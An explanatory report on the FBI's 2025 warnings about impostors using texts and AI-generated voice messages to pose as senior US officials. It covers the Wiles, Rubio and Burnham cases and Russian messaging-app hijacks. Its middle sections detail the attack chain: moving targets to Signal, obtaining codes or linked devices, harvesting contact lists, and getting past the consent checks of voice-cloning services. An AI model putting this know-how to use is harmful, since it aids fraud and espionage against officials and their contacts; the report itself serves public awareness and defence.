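# The FBI's May 2025 warning on AI voice messages impersonating senior US officials

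## The FBI's May 2025 warning and its December 2025 update

On 15 May 2025, the FBI warned the public that unknown people were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The impostors wanted access to the personal accounts of the people they contacted, many of whom were current or former officials. The FBI wrote that anyone who receives a message claiming to be from a senior official should "not assume it is authentic". In an update published on 19 December, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI gave a much earlier start date for the campaign and described a wider range of impersonated people and recipients.

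Both texts are public service announcements (PSAs) from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which the FBI runs as the central hub for reporting online crime. Victims file complaints through a form on its website. IC3 analyses them and may refer them to federal, state, local or foreign law enforcement, though it tells complainants that it cannot answer every one. People reported losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, up from $4.2 billion in 2020. IC3 also publishes warnings, and the number of each public one contains its date, so the May announcement is I-051525-PSA and the December update is I-121925-PSA. A PSA gives a short warning and advice but does not set out the FBI's evidence as an indictment would, so readers have to rely on the bureau for the dates and descriptions.

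Both texts use three terms for types of phishing, which is tricking someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful link. The FBI defines *smishing* as the malicious targeting of individuals by SMS or MMS, the two standard kinds of phone text message. *Vishing* is the same but uses voice memos, with or without an AI-generated voice. *Spear phishing* targets a specific person or group by email.

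The FBI's definition of vishing is narrower than common usage, which also includes live phone calls. The FBI is not consistent about this, since the same announcement gives advice on checking the identity of someone "calling you" and lists lag on a voice call as a warning sign. The difference matters a little because both texts describe AI-generated voice messages, not an impostor holding a live conversation in an official's cloned voice, which is harder to do.

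### The May text

The FBI said the activity had been going on since April 2025. It described the people impersonated only as "senior US officials", without giving their rank, department or branch of government. It said many of the targets were current or former senior federal or state officials and their contacts.

Some of the coverage used a stronger word than the FBI's "many". *FBI warns of fake texts, deepfake calls impersonating senior U.S. officials*, published the same day on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, said the messages went "primarily" to this group. The FBI's wording doesn't specify a share and allows for plenty of targets with no government connection.

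The messages were a way of building rapport before an attempt on the target's personal accounts, often by means of a link that seemed to lead to another messaging platform. The FBI then gave two reasons for concern:

1. Someone who gets into an official's account, personal or official, also gets trusted contact details, and can use them to go after other officials, associates and acquaintances.
2. Someone who has merely talked a target into sharing contact details can pose as the people on that list and ask for information or money.

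The second danger requires only a phone number and a plausible name, so a target who never clicked the link or lost a password could still have exposed colleagues by sharing their phone numbers to be helpful.

In May the FBI said both dangers "could" happen. It also described how the impostors "gain such access", and the present tense suggests that some attempts had worked. But it did not report that any particular official had lost an account or that anyone had paid.

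### What changed in December

| | May 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the activity | April 2025 | At least 2023 |
| People impersonated | "Senior US officials" | Senior state government, White House and cabinet-level officials; members of Congress |
| People targeted | Individuals, many of them current or former senior federal or state officials and their contacts | Individuals, including officials' family members and personal acquaintances |
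| Names to distrust | Senior US officials | Current or former senior US officials |
| Stolen contact lists | Could lead to further impersonation | Have led to new rounds of messages |
| Money and documents | Could be a later aim | Impostors have asked for overseas wire transfers and copies of passports |

The FBI listed state officials among the targets in May and among the people being impersonated in December. The December update also named officials' families and acquaintances as targets. The phrase "their contacts" in the May warning would already have covered most of them, but naming them matters in practice because an official's spouse or old friend is less likely to have a security office to call.

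The update also suggests that some targets were outside the US government, though the FBI did not list them as a group. The impostors raised topics that included bilateral relations and negotiations on trade and security policy, and their lures included a possible seat on a company's board. Such messages would suit a foreign official or a business executive better than a relative of a US official.

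The bigger change in substance is that the FBI presented a stolen contact list as a risk in May, but by December was describing what the impostors did next. CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* quoted a footnote to the update in which the FBI explained that they send out another round of messages, "this time impersonating the last victim" or some other notable person the new target might expect to hear from. The requests for money had also become specific, but the FBI's recommendations stayed almost word for word the same.

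The new start date is the biggest change to the May account. Readers of the first announcement would have thought the campaign was a few weeks old and had begun in the opening months of Donald Trump's second term. News reports also seemed to explain the timing. In covering the May warning, CyberScoop cited reports that several high-ranking members of the administration were coordinating policy from personal phones, on insecure third-party versions of encrypted apps such as Signal. An impostor's request to switch to Signal is more believable if officials really do business that way.

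That may still explain why the trick worked in 2025, if it did, but not where it came from. A 2023 start means the impersonations may have stretched back into the Biden administration, as CyberScoop noted in December. It also means that at least sixteen months passed before the first public warning. The FBI did not explain the gap. It may have recognised the pattern only after a burst of cases in April 2025, and then found earlier cases in older reports.

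It is also unclear whether the same people were behind the 2023 and 2025 cases. One group could have been active for two years or more, or several groups could have used the same inexpensive, easily copied method. The update's title refers to a single "campaign", but its first sentence uses the vaguer phrase "activity dating back to 2023", and the FBI did not specify how many people or groups were involved. Until it does, it is safer to assume that the method has been in use since 2023 than that one group has been active since then. The FBI also wrote that impostors had sent texts and AI-generated voice messages since at least 2023, but it did not date the two separately, so the sentence is weak evidence that cloned officials' voices were in circulation that early.

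### What the FBI left out

In neither announcement did the FBI name the officials who were impersonated or the people who were deceived. Press reports later named some of the officials, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The FBI also gave no count of messages, recipients or compromised accounts, and no figure for losses, although by December it was reporting requests for wire transfers. It referred to the culprits only as "malicious actors" and did not give their nationality or motive or indicate whether it had a suspect.

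Vicens (2025), in *Malicious actors using AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*, reported for Reuters that the FBI "did not immediately respond" to reporters' questions about how many people had received messages and whether the senders were criminals after money or hackers aligned with a state. On the same day, Lyngaas (2025), in *Hackers have been using AI-made voice messages to impersonate senior US officials*, wrote for CNN that the senders' identity and end goal were unclear. The December update did not answer either question.

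These gaps leave the size of the problem unclear. The wording of the May announcement could fit thirty recipients or several thousand. The aims are also unclear. Wire transfers suggest fraud, questions about security negotiations suggest espionage, and a contact list is useful for both.

The FBI does sometimes publish such details. In March 2026, it and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body responsible for civilian cyber defence, warned of attacks on users of messaging apps, chiefly Signal. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) attributes the attacks to Russian intelligence and puts their scale at roughly thousands of accounts worldwide. Three months later, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) went further and identified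 officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and others working for the Russian military services.

The Russian operation also targeted current and former US officials and also led to stolen accounts and contact lists. These similarities make Russian involvement in the impersonations conceivable, but they are not evidence of it. The Russian attackers mostly posed as Signal's automated support service, not as a cabinet secretary, and the FBI presented neither of the 2026 warnings as an update on the impersonation of officials.

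### Other frauds in officials' names

The FBI's broader figures on government impersonation scams are easy to mistake for figures on this campaign. *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), which IC3 published in September 2026, reports that from January 2025 to July 2026 the centre received nearly 61,000 complaints about people posing as police or government officials, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $26,000 a complaint.

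These are mostly phone scams against the general public. In most cases the caller accuses the victim of a crime and threatens arrest unless the victim pays. Other callers invent a missed jury summons (6,833 complaints, nearly $36 million in losses) or threaten a doctor's medical licence. Others pose as foreign police or diplomats and threaten immigrants and international students with extradition or the loss of a passport. Those scams accounted for only 1,809 complaints but more than $140 million in losses. Some scammers use AI to appear as officials on video calls.

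The figures do not measure the campaign against officials and their contacts. The mass frauds frighten strangers into paying quickly, while the impostors in the May and December announcements build rapport with selected people to get at their accounts and contacts as well as their money. A total in dollars would leave out most of that harm, such as the copying of a senator's address book. The count also starts in January 2025, at least a year after the earliest activity described in the December update. The FBI presented the September announcement as the successor to a March 2022 alert and did not mention the campaign against officials in it.

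Some cases may belong to both. A person who wired money to a false White House aide and then complained to IC3 could well be among the 61,000, but the FBI published no breakdown that would show this. The total is also not an upper limit on the number of people the campaign targeted, because many of them would have had no loss to report, and the bureau told targets to contact their own security officials as well.

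Canada's warning is closer to the FBI's. On 23 June 2025 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre issued a joint advisory titled *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025). It described messages and voice calls that impersonated senior officials and targeted business executives and senior public officials with malicious links or urgent requests for money. The advisory said some callers used AI to mimic an official's voice, whereas the FBI did not describe cloned voices on calls. It called the activity part of "a related or linked campaign" to the American one, but gave no grounds for the link and misdated the FBI's alert to April 2025, the month when the FBI said the activity began. The advisory is still early official evidence that the method had spread to Canada and reached executives, six months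 before the FBI mentioned board seats as bait.

On 15 October 2026, about three weeks before the midterm elections, the FBI warned that fraudsters were using AI to imitate candidates and campaigns in voices, images and written messages to get donations and voters' personal data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). The technique is the same as in the May 2025 warning, but the victims are ordinary voters. The FBI issued the October warning as an update to one from the 2024 election.

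The December 2025 text appears to be the FBI's most recent statement on the campaign against officials. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Beware of Scammers* (2026), last revised on 23 March 2026, still links to it. The FBI's July 2026 announcement about people posing as IC3 staff updates a separate alert, and none of the five latest public alerts on IC3's home page at the end of October 2026 concerned the campaign. The impersonations appear to have continued. WOKV's *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (August 2026) describes messages that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, reportedly exchanged with someone posing as Susie Wiles.

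## How the impersonation works, from first text to stolen account

In most cases the impostor's first contact is an ordinary text message. The FBI's December update includes a partly redacted sample in which the sender proposes a Signal call and gives a Signal number. The text will probably come from a number the target doesn't know. The FBI wrote in May that people who send fraudulent texts typically use software to generate phone numbers that aren't linked to a particular phone or subscriber. An unknown number is easy to explain away because officials do change phones. The impostor may also add a publicly available photograph of the official.

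In the short conversation that follows, the impostor raises a subject the target knows well and almost immediately asks to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. If the target's career is public, the impostor can choose this subject without inside knowledge.

On the app, the impostor keeps the target interested by discussing policy, raising the prospect of a board seat, or offering to arrange a meeting with the president or another high-ranking official. The impostor may then ask for an authentication code, a passport copy or other personal information, a wire transfer, or an introduction to someone the target knows. The FBI did not match pretexts to requests, but some pretexts could make a request seem normal. For example, a person who expects to meet the president may not be surprised when an aide asks for a copy of their passport.

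The request for an introduction looks like the most harmless of these requests and needs no technical trick. If the target agrees, the next person hears about the impersonator from someone they already trust.

### What the encrypted app does and doesn't protect

The FBI wrote in May that such attackers have traditionally used a second platform to deliver malware or links to fake login sites, though it did not explain in December why the impostors change apps so quickly. Changing apps also lets the impostor choose the name and picture on the new account.

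Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation can decrypt its messages. Neither the phone company nor the company that runs the app can read them. But encryption doesn't establish who is writing, so it protects a conversation with an impostor just as well as one with the real official.

Signal tells its users that it "does not verify profile names or identities". The display name is free text, so anyone can enter a cabinet secretary's name, or something that looks like a government email address, as the creator of a fake Marco Rubio account did in June 2025. In *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease*, Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Goldman (2025) that apps like Signal keep content secure but lack a way to verify identity.

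Signal has since added a "Name not verified" notice and a second confirmation screen for people accepting a message from someone new, according to Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings*. These changes should help against a newly created fake account, but much less against a real person's hijacked account, which the recipient may have saved as a contact years ago.

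### Two routes into an account

In May, the FBI warned that the malicious link may lead to a site that collects usernames and passwords. In December, it instead emphasized an authentication code, which lets the impostor "sync their device with the victim's contact list". It did not name the app or explain how the syncing works.

Official warnings from 2026 about hijacked Signal and WhatsApp accounts help explain why a code is so valuable by showing what an attacker can do with one. These warnings concern the separate Russian operation, though, and the people impersonating US officials may have used codes differently.

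A Signal or WhatsApp account is tied to a phone number. When someone registers the account on a new phone, the service sends a one-time code to that number to check that the person controls it. An attacker can start this process with someone else's number, but the code goes to the owner's phone, so the attacker has to persuade the owner to share it. Signal's *Staying Safe from Phishing Scams and Impersonation* describes the code as "the key to your account" and tells users never to share it.

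*Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), a 6 February notice from Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV) and federal cybersecurity office (BSI), gives the clearest official account of what happens next. It distinguishes a full account takeover from linking a device, a normal feature that lets someone use the same account on, for example, a phone and a tablet.

| | Full takeover | Linked device |
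|---|---|---|
| What the victim does | Hands over a security PIN or a code received by text | Scans a QR code that connects the attacker's device |
| What the attacker can read | Contact lists and new messages, but no earlier ones | Contact lists, new messages and the previous 45 days of messages |
| Can the attacker write as the victim? | Yes | Yes |
| What happens to the victim's access | The victim is locked out | The victim keeps the account and usually notices nothing at first |

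The FBI's word "sync" sounds more like linking a device, but a code that the victim reads out or forwards sounds more like a full takeover, so the FBI's one-line description fits neither exactly. The link and the code are also less separate than the two announcements might suggest. A diagram in the March 2026 warning from the FBI and CISA shows attackers posing as one of the victim's contacts and sending a link or QR code that connects the attackers' own device to the account.

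The attackers do all this by misusing the apps' intended features, without breaking the encryption. "Individual user accounts are being targeted", said Simone Smit, head of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026).

In June 2026 the FBI and CISA reported that the Russian attackers were now asking for Signal backup recovery keys, which open a user's stored messages. A key is more useful to an attacker than a code because it lets them read old private and group conversations as well as take over the account. The key still works if the victim opens a new account on the same phone number, so the victim has to generate a new one. The attacker still keeps any messages they have already downloaded.

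The BfV and BSI judged that a state-directed attacker was probably behind the German cases, but noted that the method is easy enough for ordinary criminals. The News International's *WhatsApp users warned over surge in 6-digit code hijack scams* (November 2026) describes fraudsters who use it by posing as WhatsApp support, a delivery service, or a contact who claims to have sent a code by mistake. Other fraudsters write from accounts they have already hijacked and ask the owner's friends for urgent money transfers.

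### Why one contact list leads to the next victim

A stolen contact list removes much of an impostor's guesswork about whom to approach and whose name will impress them. It supplies working phone numbers for people who probably know the victim, whose name the impostor can then use. The second target receives a message that plausibly comes from an acquaintance, rather than an unexpected one from a cabinet secretary.

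How convincing that message is depends on what the impostor took. An impostor who has only the list has to write from a new number or account and explain the change. If the impostor has linked a device to the victim's real account, the message comes from that account and appears below the victim's earlier conversations with the recipient. The impostor can also read those conversations first and mention a dinner or a negotiation that an outsider wouldn't know about.

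An attacker who steals one account can also read what everyone else writes in its group chats. The Dutch services warned that attackers sometimes rename a hijacked account, for example to "Deleted account", so that other members overlook it.

heise's *Signal phishing warning*, citing the magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that the attackers tricked Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament. She was one of the leaders of the Christian Democrats, whose leadership used Signal groups that included Chancellor Friedrich Merz. An examination of Merz's phone found nothing unusual, but the authorities knew of at least 300 affected people in Germany.

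### Cloning the voice

Voice-cloning software builds a model of a person's voice from a recording of them speaking. The user then types some text, and the software generates an audio file of that voice reading it, even if the person never said those words.

Cloning a voice takes only 15 to 20 seconds of recorded speech, according to Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who spoke to Hudson and Natanson for the *Washington Post* report *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. Senior politicians have hours of speeches and interviews online, so enough audio is easy to find. Farid said users upload the clip to one of many services, click a button to confirm that they have permission to use the voice, and type the message.

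He was right that a click is enough for most of the products tested by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio with six free or inexpensive products, and *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* announced the results in March 2025. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee for the organisation, Brookman (2025) named the four that asked only for a ticked box or a similar declaration: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo.

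The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required the user to speak a specific phrase before creating a clone. This is a better check, since a politician is unlikely to have recorded that phrase in public. But Consumer Reports found Descript's recorded consent statement easy to bypass, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

A newer test of one of these products had a similar result. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a service that clones a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds. Before showing the checkbox, Speechify prompted users to read out a script, but it didn't check that they had read the right words, and users could avoid the prompt by uploading an audio file.

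The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech. They then used the clone to generate the message from a January 2024 robocall, in which a fake Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The complaint is one side's case against a company, but a regulator could repeat this simple test.

Some companies try to stop users from cloning the voices of well-known people. ElevenLabs has a "no-go voices" policy, which is meant to block the cloning of certain public figures. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs and other companies, and asked ElevenLabs how often the block succeeds (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). A blocklist might protect a cabinet secretary, but it will do little for a retired official or an official's spouse, whose voice an impostor might want for a second round of the scam. The FBI has not named the software the impostors used, so it is unclear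 whether any of these safeguards hindered them.

A recorded message is easier to fake than a conversation. The impostor can write the script in advance, listen to the result and generate it again if a name sounds wrong, and the recipient can't interrupt with a question. Farid considered voicemail "particularly effective because it's not interactive".

In a live call, the impostor has to respond immediately, with the right knowledge and manner as well as the right voice. Software can now supply the voice by converting the caller's speech into another person's as they talk. Hassan's letters cite work from September 2025 in which researchers at the security company NCC Group found that people with limited skills and money could clone voices in real time. The FBI's sample text proposes a Signal call, but this doesn't show that a call in a cloned voice took place.

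### An invented example

Suppose Helen Marsh is a retired trade negotiator and Paul Adeyemi is a former colleague who now advises a foreign ministry. Both are invented, as is the commerce secretary in the story.

1. Marsh receives a text from an unknown number. The sender claims to be the commerce secretary and asks what she thinks of a tariff dispute she once worked on. *No AI needed.*
2. She replies, and the sender asks to continue on Signal. The account there has the secretary's name and official photograph. *No AI needed.*
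3. A voice message arrives in what sounds like the secretary's voice. It thanks her and mentions a possible meeting with the president. *AI needed, unless the impostor is a gifted mimic.*
4. The impostor tells her that she must confirm the meeting with a code that has just reached her phone. She sends it. *No AI needed.*
5. The impostor's device now has her contact list, on which Adeyemi appears. *No AI needed.*
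6. Adeyemi gets a message from "Helen", who says the secretary would like his advice too. *No AI needed.*

The impostor could skip the third step and still reach Adeyemi. The Russian operation is good evidence that this works, since the FBI and CISA described attackers who stole accounts with written messages, links and codes, and mentioned no cloned voices. The voice gives a doubtful person like Marsh a reason to keep going until the impostor asks for the code.

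AI can also make the written messages cheaper to produce. Brookman cited research in which generative AI cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. The saving matters little to an impostor targeting one retired negotiator, but it matters much more once the impostor has copied her address book and wants to write to everyone in it.

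## The reported impersonations of Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio

The first case to reach the press involved Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. On 29 May 2025, two weeks after the FBI's warning, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that someone had been calling and texting prominent Americans in her name. The impostor seems to have started with a copied address book. In July several news organisations obtained a State Department cable about someone impersonating Marco Rubio. In August 2026 Politico reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had exchanged messages with someone posing as Wiles, possibly the same impostor as in the first case.

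Named officials have confirmed only the outlines of the two 2025 cases. Most of the detail comes from people who spoke anonymously and, in Rubio's case, from the leaked cable.

### The false Wiles of May 2025

Wiles helped run Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and is often in touch with members of Congress who want to reach him, so a request in her name is hard to ignore. The *Journal*'s sources said the impostor contacted senators, governors, business executives and other well-known figures over several weeks. SecurityWeek's summary of the story, *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*, notes that the calls and texts did not come from Wiles's number.

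Some recipients at first thought the texts were official White House requests. The impostor asked one lawmaker for a list of people Trump might pardon and requested a cash transfer, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles Hit by Wild Impersonator*. Unnamed sources in a report carried by radio station KJLH also said the caller sometimes asked for money.

Some recipients recognized the impostor by the writing, telling the *Journal* that the grammar was off and the tone more formal than Wiles's own. The Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles* reported that the impostor also asked questions Wiles would already have known the answers to.

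Townhall's *Feds Are Investigating an Effort to Impersonate White House Chief of Staff* reports that some people who took calls heard a voice that sounded like Wiles's, which led officials to believe that the impostor had used AI. Officials do not appear to have released a recording or an analysis of one, so the voice may have been a skilled human mimic's, but a cloned voice is more likely because the software needs so little recorded speech. It is also unclear whether anyone talked with the voice or only listened to it.

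The White House learned of the impostor from the recipients. A senior White House official told Collins and Treene (*FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump's most powerful advisers*) that many recipients doubted the messages, and that some of the executives, senators and governors contacted the White House to check. The known recipients are therefore mostly the suspicious ones, because anyone who believed the false Wiles had no reason to call.

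### What happened to her phone

Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts in her personal phone. The *Journal* reported that the incident did not affect her government phone, according to The Standard's *US probes effort to impersonate White House Chief of Staff WSJ reports*.

Her reason, as the White House official described it to Collins and Treene, was that the impostor contacted only high-profile people on her list. That is a sensible inference but not a forensic finding. Another senior Republican's address book would contain many of the same senators and governors, and the White House could compare her list only with the recipients it knew about.

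Trump's public remarks the next day did not settle whether Wiles's phone had been breached, partly because reporters transcribed them differently. SecurityWeek quoted him as saying, "They breached the phone; they tried to impersonate her." Collins and Treene quoted him as saying, "I've heard that they breached her phones or they tried to impersonate her." The first version states the breach as fact, while the second presents it as hearsay and, with the word "or," leaves open whether it happened.

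Later coverage often dropped the uncertainty. In July, Hudson and Natanson wrote in their *Washington Post* report on the Rubio case that someone "breached the phone" of Wiles. But an impostor could have copied her contacts without breaching the phone, for example from an online backup or through a linked device. Nobody has explained publicly how the impostor got them. Iran hacked Trump's campaign in 2024 and stole internal documents, but the reports give no evidence of a link.

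Officials confirmed few details. An unnamed White House official confirmed the investigation, and a spokesperson for Wiles said she declined to comment. FBI director Kash Patel said on the record that the bureau took threats to the president's staff and to cybersecurity seriously. His statement did not mention the pardon list, the cash, the voice or the phone.

### The false Rubio of June 2025

The Rubio case has a better source, a cable that Rubio's office sent to all US diplomatic and consular posts on 3 July 2025. The *Washington Post*, CBS, the Associated Press and Reuters each saw or obtained the cable, and their accounts agree closely.

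In mid-June someone created a Signal account with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which was not Rubio's real email address. The impostor used text messages and Signal to contact at least five people outside the State Department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text inviting them to talk on the app. The Post reported that the messages mimicked Rubio's voice and writing style.

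In the cable, his office judged that the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate" these people with AI-generated texts and voice messages to gain access to information or accounts. The public doesn't know what the impostor asked for. Officials refused to discuss the messages' contents or name the recipients, and the *Post* could not establish whether any of them had replied.

*Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*, an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public, quotes two anonymous officials who seemed to disagree about how serious the hoaxes were. One called them unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The other said the State Department thought it "prudent" to advise all employees and foreign governments.

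Both can be right, because a crude attempt is easy to repeat and the next foreign minister might be busier or less careful. The department's description of the danger also explains why the warning was so broad. Its staff wrote that the campaign posed "no direct cyber threat to the department", but that an intruder in someone else's account could read whatever the department had shared with that person. The State Department cannot secure a foreign minister's personal phone, so a warning was one of the few things it could offer. According to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, which carries the Reuters account, the department suggested in the cable that posts warn their outside partners about fake accounts.

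The word "unsuccessful" is harder to assess. It may mean nobody lost an account or disclosed anything important, but the phrase "at least five" suggests the department was not sure it had found everyone.

On the record, department spokeswoman Tammy Bruce said only that the department knew of the incident and was "monitoring and addressing the matter". She declined to say more, citing security and the continuing investigation.

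Someone had already impersonated Rubio that spring in a fake video, in which he appeared to say that he wanted to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. The Ukrainian government rebutted the claim. The video was public, unlike the Signal account, which was for approaching selected people in private.

### The false Wiles and the British prime minister

Burnham has confirmed the core of the third case. Politico, citing four officials, reported on 17 August 2026 that he had believed he was writing to Wiles until he grew suspicious. The next day he told reporters there had been "a minimal exchange, nothing of consequence", according to STV News' *Burnham says he is not embarrassed about exchange with Trump aide impersonator*. He said he quickly realised he needed to report it, and did.

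The contact consisted only of text messages. ThePrint's *Andy Burnham was texting a fake Trump chief of staff* (2026) reported that there was no phone call or video conversation, and The Spectator's *It's no surprise that Andy Burnham was duped* (2026) also found no sign of a spoken exchange. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the impostor cloned Wiles's voice this time. The texts remain private, so the only evidence that they were harmless is the word of Burnham and of unnamed officials who share his interest in playing the matter down.

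Accounts of the timing differ:

- ThePrint and The Spectator wrote that the messages began before Burnham took office on 20 July and continued afterwards.
- Politico reported that at least some came after that date, according to Mediaite's *UK Prime Minister Duped Into Messaging Someone Pretending to be Susie Wiles*.
- The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* and CNN's Ronald (2026), in *British PM Andy Burnham exchanged messages with someone impersonating Trump's chief*, treated the timing as unclear.

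An exchange that began before 20 July and ended after it would fit all of these. Burnham had been the prime minister-in-waiting for about a month by then, so an impostor had good reason to approach him early. "Quickly" would then be a slight overstatement, since even a few messages could have stretched over days or weeks.

The British embassy in Washington raised the incident with the White House, and some people in the British government feared that Wiles had been hacked again. A White House official told NOTUS that the messages had "nothing to do with the Chief of Staff's devices being hacked" (*UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*).

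The official gave no public explanation, but the denial is plausible because the impostor needed only Burnham's number. The Washington Examiner's *Andy Burnham insists 'zero consequence' from falling for Susie Wiles impersonator* (2026) reported that several ministers' phone numbers had recently leaked online, though it is unclear whether Burnham's was among them. Ronald also reported that phishing attempts involving people associated with Wiles had continued in recent months, more than a year after the first case.

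### Older hoaxes

British ministers have been fooled before by people posing as foreign politicians. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, spent 18 minutes on the phone with someone claiming to be the prime minister of Armenia. They discussed Vladimir Putin and the poisoning in Salisbury of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent. A recording of the call later became public. Johnson probably had little idea what the Armenian leader sounded like, so the caller didn't need to copy his voice.

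In 2024 David Cameron, who then held the same post, had a video call and exchanged texts with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine. According to ThePrint, the video call convinced him that the contact was real. The Foreign Office disclosed the hoax because it feared that someone might manipulate the material. Cameron's case is weaker evidence that impostors can succeed without AI, because it is unclear from the coverage how they produced a convincing Poroshenko on video. But once the call had convinced Cameron, ordinary texts were enough to keep the deception going.

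In 2022 the ministers Ben Wallace and Priti Patel both took calls from a false Ukrainian prime minister. Wallace blamed Russian interference.

The most useful cases here are Johnson's, in which an impostor held a long live conversation with no reported use of AI, and Burnham's, in which an impostor got a prime minister to reply by text. Neither proves that a cloned voice makes no difference. A cloned voice would have mattered more if Johnson had known the real Armenian leader well, as many of the people the false Wiles called presumably knew the real Wiles.

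### One campaign or several

The three recent cases have less in common than the shared headlines might suggest.

| | False Wiles, 2025 | False Rubio, 2025 | False Wiles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Phone calls and texts | Texts and Signal voicemails | Texts |
| Known recipients | Senators, governors, executives and others | Three foreign ministers, a governor, a member of Congress | The British prime minister |
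| Reported requests | A pardon list and cash | A move to Signal | None made public |
| AI-generated voice | Officials believed so | Yes, according to the cable | None reported |
| Source of the phone numbers | Reportedly Wiles's personal contacts | Unknown | Unknown |

According to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the cable likened the Rubio case to a May 2025 incident, investigated by the FBI, in which someone impersonated other senior officials. That could mean the Wiles calls or the wider campaign in the FBI's warning. The similar method is weak evidence that the same person or group was responsible, because a copycat could have learned it from public sources. By the time the false Rubio account appeared in mid-June, the FBI had published an outline of the method and the press had spent two weeks describing the Wiles calls.

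The Washington Examiner, citing the *Journal*, reported that FBI officials had told the White House they did not suspect a foreign country in the Wiles case. The information came from unnamed sources in the first weeks of the inquiry, and the FBI does not appear to have confirmed it or said whether it still holds that view. It also concerns only foreign governments, so criminals abroad could still be responsible. The request for cash fits that possibility fairly well.

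The approach to three foreign ministers looks more like espionage, but a fraudster or a prankster might also try it. One group could therefore be behind both the Wiles and Rubio cases, and there is some support for this because both impostors contacted governors and members of Congress. But separate people using the same easy trick would explain the evidence just as well. The link to Burnham's correspondent is even weaker, since it consists of little more than Wiles's name.

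### The Russian email campaign

The cable mentions Russia in connection with a different operation, which began in April 2025. Someone posing as a fictitious State Department official emailed the personal Gmail accounts of think-tank scholars, Eastern European activists and dissidents, journalists and former department officials, using a fake "@state.gov" address and the branding of a State Department bureau. Industry partners attributed the emails to a hacker associated with the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. CBS News described the operation as unrelated to the Rubio case.

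The details closely match a campaign Google calls UNC6293. *What's in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025) describes how the attackers targeted academics and critics of Russia from at least April to early June 2025. They built rapport by email, then persuaded their targets to create an app-specific password, a 16-character code that lets older email programs into a Google account without the usual second login step. With that code, the attackers could keep reading the victim's mail.

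Keir Giles, a British expert on Russian information operations, was one of the targets. On 22 May he received an invitation to a consultation from "Claudie S. Weber", supposedly a State Department adviser. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group that investigates digital attacks, could find no such person. The sender used Gmail but copied in four "@state.gov" addresses, apparently knowing that the department's mail server does not return messages sent to nonexistent addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Expert Falls Prey to Elite Hackers Disguised as US Officials* describes more than ten email exchanges. When Giles couldn't make the proposed date, the attackers didn't press him and suggested setting up the platform for later. He became slightly suspicious but followed the setup steps, using a different account from the one they wanted.

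The attribution to the SVR is less certain than the cable suggested. Google's researchers thought the attackers were likely Russian state-sponsored, but had only "low confidence" in a connection to APT29, the hacking group usually linked to the SVR.

This operation resembles the Rubio impersonation in using the State Department's name and, if the FBI's account of rapport-building applies to the Rubio case, in its patience. But its victims, channel and technical method were different. The attackers also invented their official, so they had no real person's voice to clone. The campaign shows that Russian hackers were impersonating the department that spring, which makes Russian involvement in the Rubio case possible, but the cable covers both cases and names no suspect in the Rubio case.

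### Arrests in another case

By early December 2026, US authorities did not appear to have announced an arrest or charges, or named a culprit, in the Wiles, Rubio or Burnham cases. Impersonating a federal officer to deceive someone or obtain something is already a crime, so prosecutors would not need a new law to bring charges.

Prosecutors have made more progress against impostors who posed as business executives. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took at least $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. Kapko (2026) reported in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* that the men targeted thousands of victims. The largest loss Kapko listed was almost $11.6 million, from a British financial technology company.

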